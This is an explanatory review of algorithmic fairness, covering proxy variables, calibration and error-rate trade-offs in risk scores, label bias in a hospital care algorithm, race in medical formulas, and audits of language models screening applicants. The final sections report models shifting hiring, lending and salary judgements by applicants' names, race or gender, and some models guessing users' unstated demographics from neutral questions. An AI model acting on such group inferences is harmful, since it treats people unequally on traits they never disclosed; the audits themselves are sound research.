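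Whether the averaged score is an improvement depends on what c represents. Grabowicz and colleagues simulated decisions based only on relevant fields, added discrimination to them, and trained models on the result. On average, their method came closer to the original decisions than existing fairness methods did. In that simulation, c represented only discrimination, so removing it corrected the scores. In Case 2, c is a real difference in repayment, and removing it makes the scores less accurate.

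Yang and Dobbie used the New York data to test two statistical corrections for proxy effects. They found that both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, instead alters the proxy field itself. For example, a long credit history can reveal that a borrower is older. A lender could cap the recorded length so that it no longer identifies older people but still separates new borrowers from established ones. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, automates this by training a second model to adjust the field, using group membership only during training.

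*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* raises a more basic objection to purging race from a model's inputs. The method treats race as one field and its proxies as others, but officials have historically used features such as ancestry, religion and birthplace to decide a person's race. If those features are part of what race is, subtracting the coefficient on a recorded race field does not fully remove race.

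### The objection to using group only in training

Other methods use group membership in training to produce a model that never sees the group field when it makes decisions but still selects members of each group at similar rates. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods "disparate learning processes". They appeal to developers who want more equal results but fear that using group as a direct input would be disparate treatment. Lipton and colleagues argue that these methods still use group indirectly, through other fields, and that this is worse than using it directly.

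If the other fields, x, determine a person's group, a, exactly, then some function g(x) recovers it. Any rule f(x, a) that uses the group field can then be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decision about every person without using that field. Lipton and colleagues see no reason to consider the rewritten rule less suspect than the original.

More often, the other fields only partly reveal a person's group, so the method sorts people by how typical of their group they look. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants whom past employers had judged on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. A disparate learning process nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with 12 or more years of experience because their hair was short,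 and accepted some less experienced men because theirs was long.

They found the same effect in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other fields predicted gender only a little better than chance. Even so, the method moved 43 students from admission to rejection, and 5 of them were women whose files resembled those of male applicants.

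Lipton and colleagues prefer to set a separate threshold for each group. This keeps the ranking within each group, and they prove that, for any pair of selection rates, it is at least as accurate as a disparate learning process if the developer knows the true probabilities. In the admissions data, the disparate learning process could raise women's admission rate to at most 77.6% of men's. Separate thresholds made the two rates nearly equal and lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

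*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends the argument to incentives. An admissions model of this kind would favour applicants from subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants from machine learning. The model would penalise women who had gone into machine learning, so it could deepen the imbalance it was meant to correct.

The hair-length problem does not arise with train-then-mask. When group is in the training data, hair length gets a coefficient of about zero, and the method has no target for equal hiring rates that would raise it again. Lipton and colleagues also object that the methods they criticize distort the predicted probabilities until it is unclear what the numbers mean, and this objection does apply to train-then-mask. For example, the 70% score in Case 2 is not the repayment rate of short-history applicants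 in A, in B or in the two combined.

### What counts as a proxy

A developer who tells a system not to use proxies has to decide which fields are proxies, and neither courts nor programmers have agreed on a definition. The fields that might count as proxies differ widely. One is the postcode in Case 2. Another is first-generation status in an example from Hellman, where a university that may not consider race gives preference to students whose families include no college graduates, in order to admit more Black and Latino applicants.

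| What makes a field a proxy | Postcode in Case 2 | First-generation preference |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the group | Yes, strongly | Yes, less strongly |
| Causal influence on the decision | Yes, if someone has labelled it a proxy | Yes, if someone has labelled it a proxy |
| A step in the program that matches the group and affects the result | Yes, to a high degree | Only weakly |
| Usefulness that comes only from tracking the group | Yes | Depends on the university's goal |

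**Correlation.** Among all applicants, 90% of people in North belong to B, compared with 10% in South. First-generation status is less strongly correlated with race. This definition is too broad because it covers almost every field. Tschantz warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing", because the strength of a correlation depends on the population. A field might be unrelated to race across Georgia but closely related to it in Atlanta.

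An average correlation can also miss a proxy. If a field is 1 for a few members of B and 0 for everyone else, it gives little information about most people but identifies those few with certainty. Sharma therefore looks for a field's most revealing values and measures how much more common they are inside the group than outside it. For North, the ratio is 90% to 10%, or 9. Proxies for small groups would rarely meet a fixed cut-off such as "95% of the people with this value belong to the group", which would require a ratio of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

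**Causal influence.** Correlation does not show whether a model uses the field. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, ask what would happen if someone set the proxy P to a different value. A predictor R is free of proxy discrimination if its distribution stays the same for any two values p and p′:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

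Here "do" means changing the field directly, not just looking at people who already have that value. The blind model in Case 2 fails because moving an applicant from North to South raises the score by 14.8 points. Pope and Sydnor's method produces a model that passes.

Deleting the proxy is not always enough to pass this test. If living in North also lowers another field X, a model that uses X still responds to the postcode. When the postcode P changes X linearly with slope β, Kilbertus and colleagues base the prediction on X − βP, so the model has to use the postcode to remove its effect on X.

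Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as any field that is influenced by the protected attribute and that people choose to label a proxy. They also allow for "resolving" variables, through which the attribute may acceptably affect the decision. An admissions office could label first-generation status as either, so the definition alone doesn't determine which fields to test.

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) test a model by looking for an intermediate step in its computation that is strongly associated with the group and affects the output. The step and the group must each predict the other. Without this two-way condition, most machine-learning models would fail the test, because their inputs taken together usually predict any protected attribute.

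One example is a bank that sees applicants' zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If it accepts people from one white and one Black zip code, it uses zip code but not as a proxy for race. If it accepts keen applicants from the white zip codes and lukewarm ones from the Black zip codes, approval rates may be equal, and an audit of results would then find nothing. But the bank's program still sorts people by race in an intermediate step, which someone who can read the code can find.

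In Case 2, the step that checks whether a person lives in North comes close to checking whether they belong to B. First-generation status is a poor proxy for race, because many white applicants are first-generation and many Black and Latino applicants are not. Datta and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether a particular use of a proxy is acceptable.

Hellman reports that the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz count a field as a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. In their example, a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a similar case, in which two fields predict loan default only because they are linked to divorce, and lose their predictive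 power once marital status is in the model.

In the earlier algebra, this means b is zero and c·d is not. The postcode in Case 2 meets this condition exactly. Real postcodes usually don't, as Hellman objects, because they also track wealth and income and so would still predict repayment among people of the same race. In the variant where North has a 5-point effect of its own, three-quarters of the postcode's coefficient comes from group, but the postcode falls outside the definition because of the word "only". A developer could avoid this all-or-nothing result by comparing the size of c·d with that of b.

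Sharma objects that the account makes a field's status depend on what the model is predicting, and that testing it requires outcome data. For example, if the university prefers first-generation students to achieve racial diversity, first-generation status is useful only because it tracks race, but it is useful for other reasons if the goal is to find students who have done well with little family help.

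Tschantz found that such definitions combine a few recurring conditions: the field can predict the protected attribute, the decision depends on the field, the attribute itself goes unused, and the results differ by group. Some definitions also depend on causation, such as whether banning the attribute caused the model to use the field instead. The postcode meets all of these conditions, since a model that includes the group field gives the postcode a coefficient of zero. The first-generation preference also meets most of them, if the university adopted it because it could no longer consider race.

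Hellman argues that calling a field a proxy matters only if it means that people should treat the field like the protected attribute, and that this depends on what discrimination is. If discrimination means acting for a certain reason, the university's first-generation preference counts as a proxy because officials chose it for its link with race, but the lender's postcode does not because nobody chose it for that link. Hellman thinks that causes matter and reasons have no special status, and that the law protects race and sex because decisions based on them tend to demean people. On her view, the first-generation preference is not a proxy for race, but marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, is a proxy for sex. She considers a postcode in lending a closer case, but a plausible proxy because of the well-known history of banks refusing loans to Black neighbourhoods.

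## What calibrating to outcomes achieves and what it assumes

Methods that stop a model from using proxies usually give up calibration. How much a developer loses depends on what calibration guarantees and how reliable the outcome records are.

### Calibration within each group

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, state calibration within groups as a count. If N(g, v) people in group g have a score of v, and R(g, v) of them repay, then for every group and every score

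R(g, v) = v · N(g, v)

The blind score of 74.3% in Case 1 of the lending example fails this test, because 60% of short-history applicants in group A repay, compared with 80% in group B.

| Short-history applicants in Case 1 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 500 |
| Repayers implied by a score of 74.3% | 149 | 371 |
| Actual repayers | 120 | 400 |

The score predicts 29 too many repayers in A and 29 too few in B. The errors cancel, so a lender who checks only the total of 520 won't notice them.

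Some scores, such as the 1-to-10 COMPAS score for criminal risk, are not probabilities. For these, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a weaker definition of calibration. It requires that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group, whatever that rate is. The blind score fails this test too, but some useless scores pass it. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a score equal to one minus the true risk, which ranks everyone backwards.

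### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk by the COMPAS risk score. Northpointe, its developer, replied that defendants labelled high risk went on to reoffend at similar rates in both groups. Both statements were true of the same data. Chouldechova showed that when overall reoffending rates differ between groups, a score that meets Northpointe's standard must have some imbalance in error rates.

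Her argument needs four quantities for each group:

- p is the base rate, here the share of defendants who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk.

In a group of n people, the tool correctly flags n·p·(1 − FNR) reoffenders and wrongly flags n·(1 − p)·FPR others. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. So

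(1 − p)·FPR / (p·(1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates (p), their FPRs have to differ. In the Broward County data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The table applies those base rates to an invented tool with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 30% in both groups.

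| Per 1,000 defendants | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffend and are labelled high risk | 357 | 273 |
| Do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| Do not reoffend but are labelled high risk | 238 | 182 |
| False positive rate | 48.6% | 29.8% |

To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 29.8% without changing its PPV, the tool would have to miss 57% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%.

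Differences in error rates matter when a label changes how a court treats someone. Chouldechova considers a policy in which high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the gap between the groups' average penalties is the difference in their false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. With a minimum of one year and a maximum of three, the gap in the example is about four and a half months.

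Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result that applies to scores before anyone picks a threshold. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

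The reason fits in a few lines. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would default. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless y = 1 and x = 0, in which case the score is never wrong. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also show that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

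Equal base rates make balance possible but don't guarantee it. In Case 1 the base rates are 84% and 85%, yet the calibrated scores of people who would default average 75% in A and 83% in B. A lender could remove almost all of that gap by giving each applicant their group's base rate as a score, but the score would then no longer separate people who would repay from people who would default.

### The case for accurate estimates and one threshold

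The theorems show that a developer has to give something up, but not what. Corbett-Davies and Goel would give up equal error rates. They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership if it improves the estimate, and then applying the same threshold to everyone, so that people with the same estimated risk get the same decision. If a given mistake does the same harm whoever it affects, this rule also does the most good overall.

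Equalising error rates usually requires a different threshold for each group. In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that judges should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of such an offence. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would move the threshold to 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The 2018 text swaps these two figures, but its discussion fits only this order.) A judge would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that much of the harm from the lenient threshold would fall on Black communities, while the harm from the strict one would fall on white defendants.

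They also deny that a higher false positive rate for a group shows that the tool has worse information about that group. Their model ranked Black defendants by risk about as well as white ones. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, it rated the reoffender as riskier 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants. When they blurred the Black defendants' scores by averaging low-risk and high-risk people together, the false positive rate fell. By the time it matched the white rate, the scores ranked such pairs correctly only 57% of the time, little better than a coin toss. So a developer could equalize false positive rates by throwing away information about Black defendants, and which of them were detained would then depend largely on chance.

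A risk estimate sometimes has to use a person's group to be accurate. The sex-blind COMPAS score, for example, overstates women's risk. With a score that used sex, judges could detain fewer people, particularly women, without any loss of public safety. Some judges already mentally discount women's scores. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016 because it makes the estimates more accurate.

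The argument for one threshold assumes that a decision does equal harm to everyone, and it is weaker where that is false. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining someone without children, which would justify a higher threshold for single parents. The decision about one person can also affect the value of choosing another. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss this in a 2023 revision with three co-authors, using the example of a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class. They prove that popular formal fairness criteria almost always lead the college to choose one policy when another would do better on both goals. They think the college should decide openly how much each goal is worth, because no fairness formula can determine that.

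Using one threshold doesn't remove the burden that Chouldechova describes. Even with accurate estimates, people who would never have reoffended face detention more often if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. One threshold ensures only that the judge applies the same standard to them as to everyone else with the same estimated risk.

### Calibrated scores that hide discrimination

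Calibration on its own is a weak test. Suppose the lender in Case 2 earns $200 on a repaid loan and loses $800 on a default, so its threshold is 80%. With job history and group in the model, it approves all 1,000 people in A and the 500 in B with long histories. If it then stops using job history for group B, every B applicant gets a score of 75%. The scores are still calibrated, because 75% is B's true repayment rate, but the lender now refuses everyone in B, including the 500 with long histories, who repay at a rate of 90%.

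The new score is still calibrated, but the lender's strategy can be detected from the $50,000 in expected profit that it passes up. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this kind of strategy to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. A bank that scores people only by neighbourhood can be calibrated for Black and white applicants and still turn down creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with many defaults. A careless developer who leaves out a useful field could do the same thing by accident.

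Coarse labels can hide discrimination too. If a court sees only "low", "medium" and "high", the developer can set different risk cutoffs for each group and still have each label match the same average risk in both. A judge who detains everyone labelled "high" would then be stricter with one group without knowing it. An auditor therefore has to check the score's calibration and also compare the score with the best prediction the available fields allow.

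Real credit scores are less informative about some groups even when nobody has deliberately discarded information. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) reports that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US score, predicts default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Good borrowers in those groups are therefore harder to tell apart from bad ones, as in Phelps's model when the test is less reliable.

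### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

So far, the recorded outcome has been what the decision-maker cares about. Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome mismeasures what they care about in ways that differ by group, and calibration reproduces this bias. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered the others in the top 45%.

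The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs over the next year about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients' costs averaged $35,541 and white patients' costs averaged $34,059. The algorithm was therefore group-blind and close to calibrated for cost.

The score was poorly calibrated to health. At the score where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than white patients with the same score. These gaps arose because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients can find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work. The researchers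 also point to distrust and to how doctors treat Black patients.

Adding race to this model would hardly have helped, because its cost predictions were already nearly right in each group and recalibrating them would barely have changed anyone's score. Predicting a different outcome did help. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data, again without race, that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

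In a separate simulation, the researchers kept replacing healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next patients in line were equally healthy. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' judgement had corrected little of the problem, since 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, close to the 18.3% expected from random choice among patients with similar scores. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on an outcome that combined cost and health, and this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

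Criminal justice has a similar problem because courts record arrests and convictions, not crimes. Suppose 30% of people in both groups commit an offence, but police arrest half of the offenders in A and 80% of those in B. A score calibrated to arrests would rate A at 15% and B at 24%, although both groups offend at the same rate. A blind model would give everyone the same score. So when the label is biased, using group membership can make a model worse at comparing people's risk of offending, even though it fits the records better.

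A model can learn to correct for bias in its inputs if the outcome is recorded accurately. For example, if police arrest Black drug sellers more often than white ones, a past drug arrest is weaker evidence of a Black defendant's behaviour, and a model that uses race can learn to give it less weight. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore regard biased inputs as fairly easy to correct and biased outcome labels as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair prediction. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, because the racial make-up of people arrested for it roughly matches what victims report. Loan default is an even better label, since a missed payment is the event the lender wants to predict.

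### Missing outcomes and missing group records

A lender can observe repayment only among people it lends to, and a court can observe reoffending only among defendants it releases. In Case 1, the blind lender refuses everyone with a short history, so its repayment records cover only people with long histories, who repay at 90% in both groups. If it checks calibration on its own loans, it will find no error, because all the faulty scores belong to people it turned away.

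Lending to a few of the short-history applicants in B helps the model estimate their repayment rate only if the lender doesn't choose them using information the model lacks. Suppose a loan officer interviews all 500 and approves the most promising 100, of whom 95 repay. A model trained on those repayments but not on the officer's impressions would estimate a 95% repayment rate for all 500, when the true rate is 80%.

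Researchers have found partial ways around the problem. *How Costly is Noise?* uses rejected mortgage applicants' records on other debts, such as car loans, as a stand-in for how they would have repaid a mortgage. This is reasonable because, among people who did get a mortgage, default on other loans closely tracked default on the mortgage. Some judges release more defendants than others, and researchers can use that variation to estimate what similar detained defendants would have done if released. The first method doesn't work for applicants with no other loans, and the second doesn't work for a kind of defendant whom every judge detains. An exploring algorithm, like the one Li and colleagues tested in hiring, can fill such gaps.

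Checking calibration also requires group records, which a blind lender may not have. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, note that US credit card companies may not ask applicants their race but still have to show that they don't discriminate. They propose adding random errors to people's answers before the company sees them. Suppose each short-history applicant in Case 1 reports their true group with probability 75% and the other group otherwise. Repayment would then be about 69% among those who report A and 78% among those who report B. These figures understate the gap, but a lender who knows how often the answers are wrong can use them to estimate the true rates of 60% and 80%. No single answer reveals a person's group for certain. However, the lender needs more data for an equally precise estimate.

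### Outcomes that earlier decisions shaped

Even a complete and accurate record may partly reflect how institutions treated people before, as in the Coate–Loury model of hiring. A lending decision can also affect later ones, because a household that a bank refuses doesn't build up the wealth that homeowners do over the years. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) models how a mortgage approval procedure could perpetuate financial inequality between Black and white applicants in this way. The available data limit such models, because the public US mortgage records don't include late payments or defaults, and people who expect a refusal may never apply.

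Policing can also distort crime records. If a department sends officers to the places where it recorded the most crime last year, it will record more crime there this year, even if crime is no more common there than elsewhere. A model trained on those records would direct officers to the same places again. Detention may also make people more likely to reoffend. If it does, a prediction based on how people behave after release overstates the risk they posed before they were detained.

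Calibration can't distinguish these cases from ones where the institution played no part in causing the difference. A score of 60% may be the correct repayment rate today even if the rate would have been 80% without past refusals. A lender who uses the score will avoid losses now, but the score is not an estimate of what would happen if the lender kept a new policy for ten years.

### Who gains from better prediction

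A more accurate model can benefit some groups more than others. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared two models of default on US mortgages, a traditional statistical model (logistic regression) and a machine-learning model (a random forest). The machine-learning model predicted default more accurately in every group, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from it. According to FinRegLab's summary of the paper, approvals would probably rise in all groups, while average interest rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

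A more accurate model can leave one group worse off because it replaces a single estimate for many people with a separate estimate for each. When a pool with an average repayment rate of 75% contains some people at 90% and others at 60%, those at 90% get cheaper loans and those at 60% pay more or are refused. If one group has more people at 60%, its members are worse off on average. Fuster and colleagues distinguish two sources of such effects. A flexible model may capture a more complicated relationship between a borrower's finances and default, or it may reconstruct an excluded trait such as race from proxies. A lender would have to know which source is responsible before trying to correct the effect.

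Researchers disagree about how much people with poor credit scores benefit from better models. *Credit Scores* (2024) finds that its model improves on the conventional score most for borrowers at the bottom of the distribution. It describes *How Costly is Noise?* as more pessimistic, concluding that sophisticated models do little for disadvantaged borrowers because the main problem is in their data. A better algorithm can't make up for a credit file that contains little to learn from.

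### Race in medical formulas

The medical profession has had to decide whether to keep race in formulas that doctors already use. The case for keeping it is fairly strong in diabetes screening. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite Aggarwal and colleagues, who argue that using race along with age and body mass index gives more precise and equitable estimates of risk. A blood test then shows who has the disease, and there are enough tests for everyone who would benefit, so making estimates more accurate for one group does not disadvantage another.

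Lung tests are harder because the doctor compares a patient with what is normal, and someone has to decide what normal means. Suppose healthy people breathe out 4.0 litres on average in group A and 3.6 litres in group B, and doctors investigate anyone below 80% of the average. With separate standards, the cut-offs are 3.2 litres for A and 2.9 for B, so doctors don't investigate a patient from B who breathes out 3.0 litres. With a single standard based on an average of 3.8 litres, the cut-off is just over 3.0, so they do investigate that patient. But they no longer investigate a patient from A who breathes out 3.1 litres.

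The separate standards are more accurate if the gap between the groups comes from harmless differences in build, but if B's lungs are smaller because its members have breathed worse air, the separate standard treats an injury as normal. In 2023 a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided that doctors should not consider race and ethnicity when interpreting lung tests. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes this as a response to lung disease going undiagnosed in Black patients.

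Kidney formulas estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of a waste product, creatinine. The formula that became standard in the US after 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. This raised an estimate of 55 to 64, above the cut-off of 60 that doctors commonly use for kidney disease. In 2021 US kidney societies recommended a new formula without race. If creatinine levels differ between groups with equally healthy kidneys, a formula fitted to everyone together will give estimates that are too low for Black patients and too high for others, like the blind score for two groups of borrowers. Unlike the need for extra care, kidney function can be measured directly, so researchers can check how large those errors are. A lower estimate can get a Black patient a diagnosis or a place on the transplant list sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce or withhold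 a drug that the kidneys clear.

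## What language models infer about people and how much weight they give it

When a language model ranks patients or job applicants, its answer depends on the text it learned from, its developer's later training and the wording of the request. Unlike a credit model or a kidney formula, it usually has no separate weight for each factor that was fitted to records, so researchers can't look up how much a name or a postcode counts. They have to change that detail in the file and see whether the answer changes.

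### How a paired test works

In a paired test, a researcher separately gives a decision-maker two copies of a file that differ only in the group signal, often a name. Agan and Starr used a version of this method on employers. The method suits language models well because a researcher can run tens of thousands of pairs cheaply, and the model processes the second copy with no record of the first.

Pairs in which both copies get the same answer don't affect the result. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the copy with a White-sounding name gets an interview, c the number in which only the copy with a Black-sounding name does, and n the number of all pairs. The gap in interview rates is then

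(b − c)/n

The test shows whether a signal changes decisions, but not whether the change was warranted. Suppose an auditor swaps the group label in the files from Case 1 of the lending example. The calibrated lender approves a short-history applicant labelled B and refuses the same applicant labelled A, so it fails the test. A lender who refuses everyone in B out of dislike also fails. The blind lender passes, although it turns away 500 people in B who would repay at a rate of 80%. A paired test therefore checks the group-blind rule. It can't check calibration, because that requires real outcomes and the applicants are invented.

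A model can also pass a name-swap test by ignoring names, yet still treat people differently because of what the rest of the file reveals about their group. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. When names and pronouns were swapped, most of the eight models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, rated women and minority applicants moderately higher. Deleting names, pronouns and other obvious signs of group barely changed how often GPT-3.5 recommended each group relative to the others, and the remaining text still revealed applicants' race and gender fairly well.

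### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest of the recent hiring audits. It used about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, with four pairs of candidates written for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each of 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

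GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured the White-coded name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and the Black-coded name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with about 83,000 applications to large US employers found a similar gap among human recruiters, 1.6 points by Gao and colleagues' account and 2.1 points by another.

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The two smallest gaps among the nine could be chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Results for gender followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender data favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

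Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models to behave. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their comparison includes only one earlier model. Size and design also seem to matter. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-coded names, while the bigger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had almost none. Results for one model are therefore weak evidence about another, or about the screening software at issue in the US class action against Workday.

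The average gap also understates how often a name changed the answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the two candidates got different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). About 2,180 of those favored the Black-coded name and 1,460 the White-coded one, so most of the changes cancelled out in the average.

Averages can also hide differences in how much weight a model gives the rest of a person's file. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 invented freelancer profiles against 16 project descriptions. Perceived gender and ethnicity made little difference to the scores on average, but the weight given to signs of productivity varied by group. In Phelps's model, a test that was less reliable for one group had a similar effect.

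### Where the audits disagree

In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate applicants for a loan, a final job interview and a flat on a scale from 0 to 100. He stated each applicant's race and sex outright instead of hinting at them with a name, and kept the finances or work record the same for every applicant in a given setting. On average across the models, Black applicants scored 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than White applicants, and women scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than men.

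White men without degrees were rated lowest in all three settings, 2.9 to 3.7 points behind Black women with degrees. However, the degree alone accounts for 1.2 to 2.1 points of that difference. Education is not a protected attribute, and it may help predict who will repay a loan or do well in a job. The ratings can't show whether the models gave it too much weight. Claude Sonnet 5 didn't fit the pattern, as it gave Black applicants lower credit ratings than White applicants.

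Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, found much less when they tested three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B on hiring, lending and medical triage, using names that signalled one of six combinations of race and gender. They also found a mistake in an earlier draft of their work that could affect other audits. Suppose a model's score for the same file varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Two runs will differ by about 2.3 points on average. The highest and lowest scores for six versions of the file will differ by about 5.1 points on average, even if names have no effect. An auditor who divides the six-way spread by the two-run difference will get a ratio of about 2.25 and may mistake it for discrimination. The earlier draft had reported a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity.

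After correcting for this, Morla and colleagues found a consistent ordering of the groups in 4 of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt, all in hiring. Files with White men's names scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of the four, Claude Sonnet recommended advancing 50% of the files with White men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names. The lending and triage tests showed no clear effect, but they used only 12 profiles each and could easily have missed a small one. Names also suggest social class, so the hiring effect may not be due to race and gender alone.

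An audit of salary estimates found a gender difference in the opposite direction. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men than for women in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences by race were less consistent.

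Part of this gap came from wording. The man's version might describe the applicant as "decisive" and a "technical lead", while the woman's used "empathetic" and "people manager". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models, Keita and colleagues varied these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in every case. When the descriptions were the same, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role.

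The choice of models may partly explain the disagreement. Keita and colleagues used mostly older or smaller ones, including GPT-3.5, which also favoured men in Gao and colleagues' audit. The question the models answered may also matter, because a salary estimate is partly a prediction of what employers pay, and employers still tend to pay men more than comparable women. A model could therefore predict the market accurately and still give an employer a bad basis for setting pay. This would be label bias, which a paired test can't distinguish from a mistaken inference about women's work.

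These audits all find that the gaps are usually small, and in most of the recent evidence on hiring decisions and ratings, the gaps favour women and Black applicants. A language model does not necessarily have the same biases as human recruiters, and a developer cannot necessarily correct for models' biases by pushing every model in the same direction.

### Traits that nobody stated

A model can respond to a person's group only if something in the text suggests it. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) asked 18 models to infer a writer's gender, race, wealth and education, and whether the writer lived in a city, from each of 212 everyday questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise. The questions contained no direct evidence of these traits, so the right response was to decline.

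GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The models mostly guessed that the writer was male, White, urban, well off and highly educated. One model guessed that the person asking about a cruise was White and female, on the grounds that White people take more cruises and women plan ahead.

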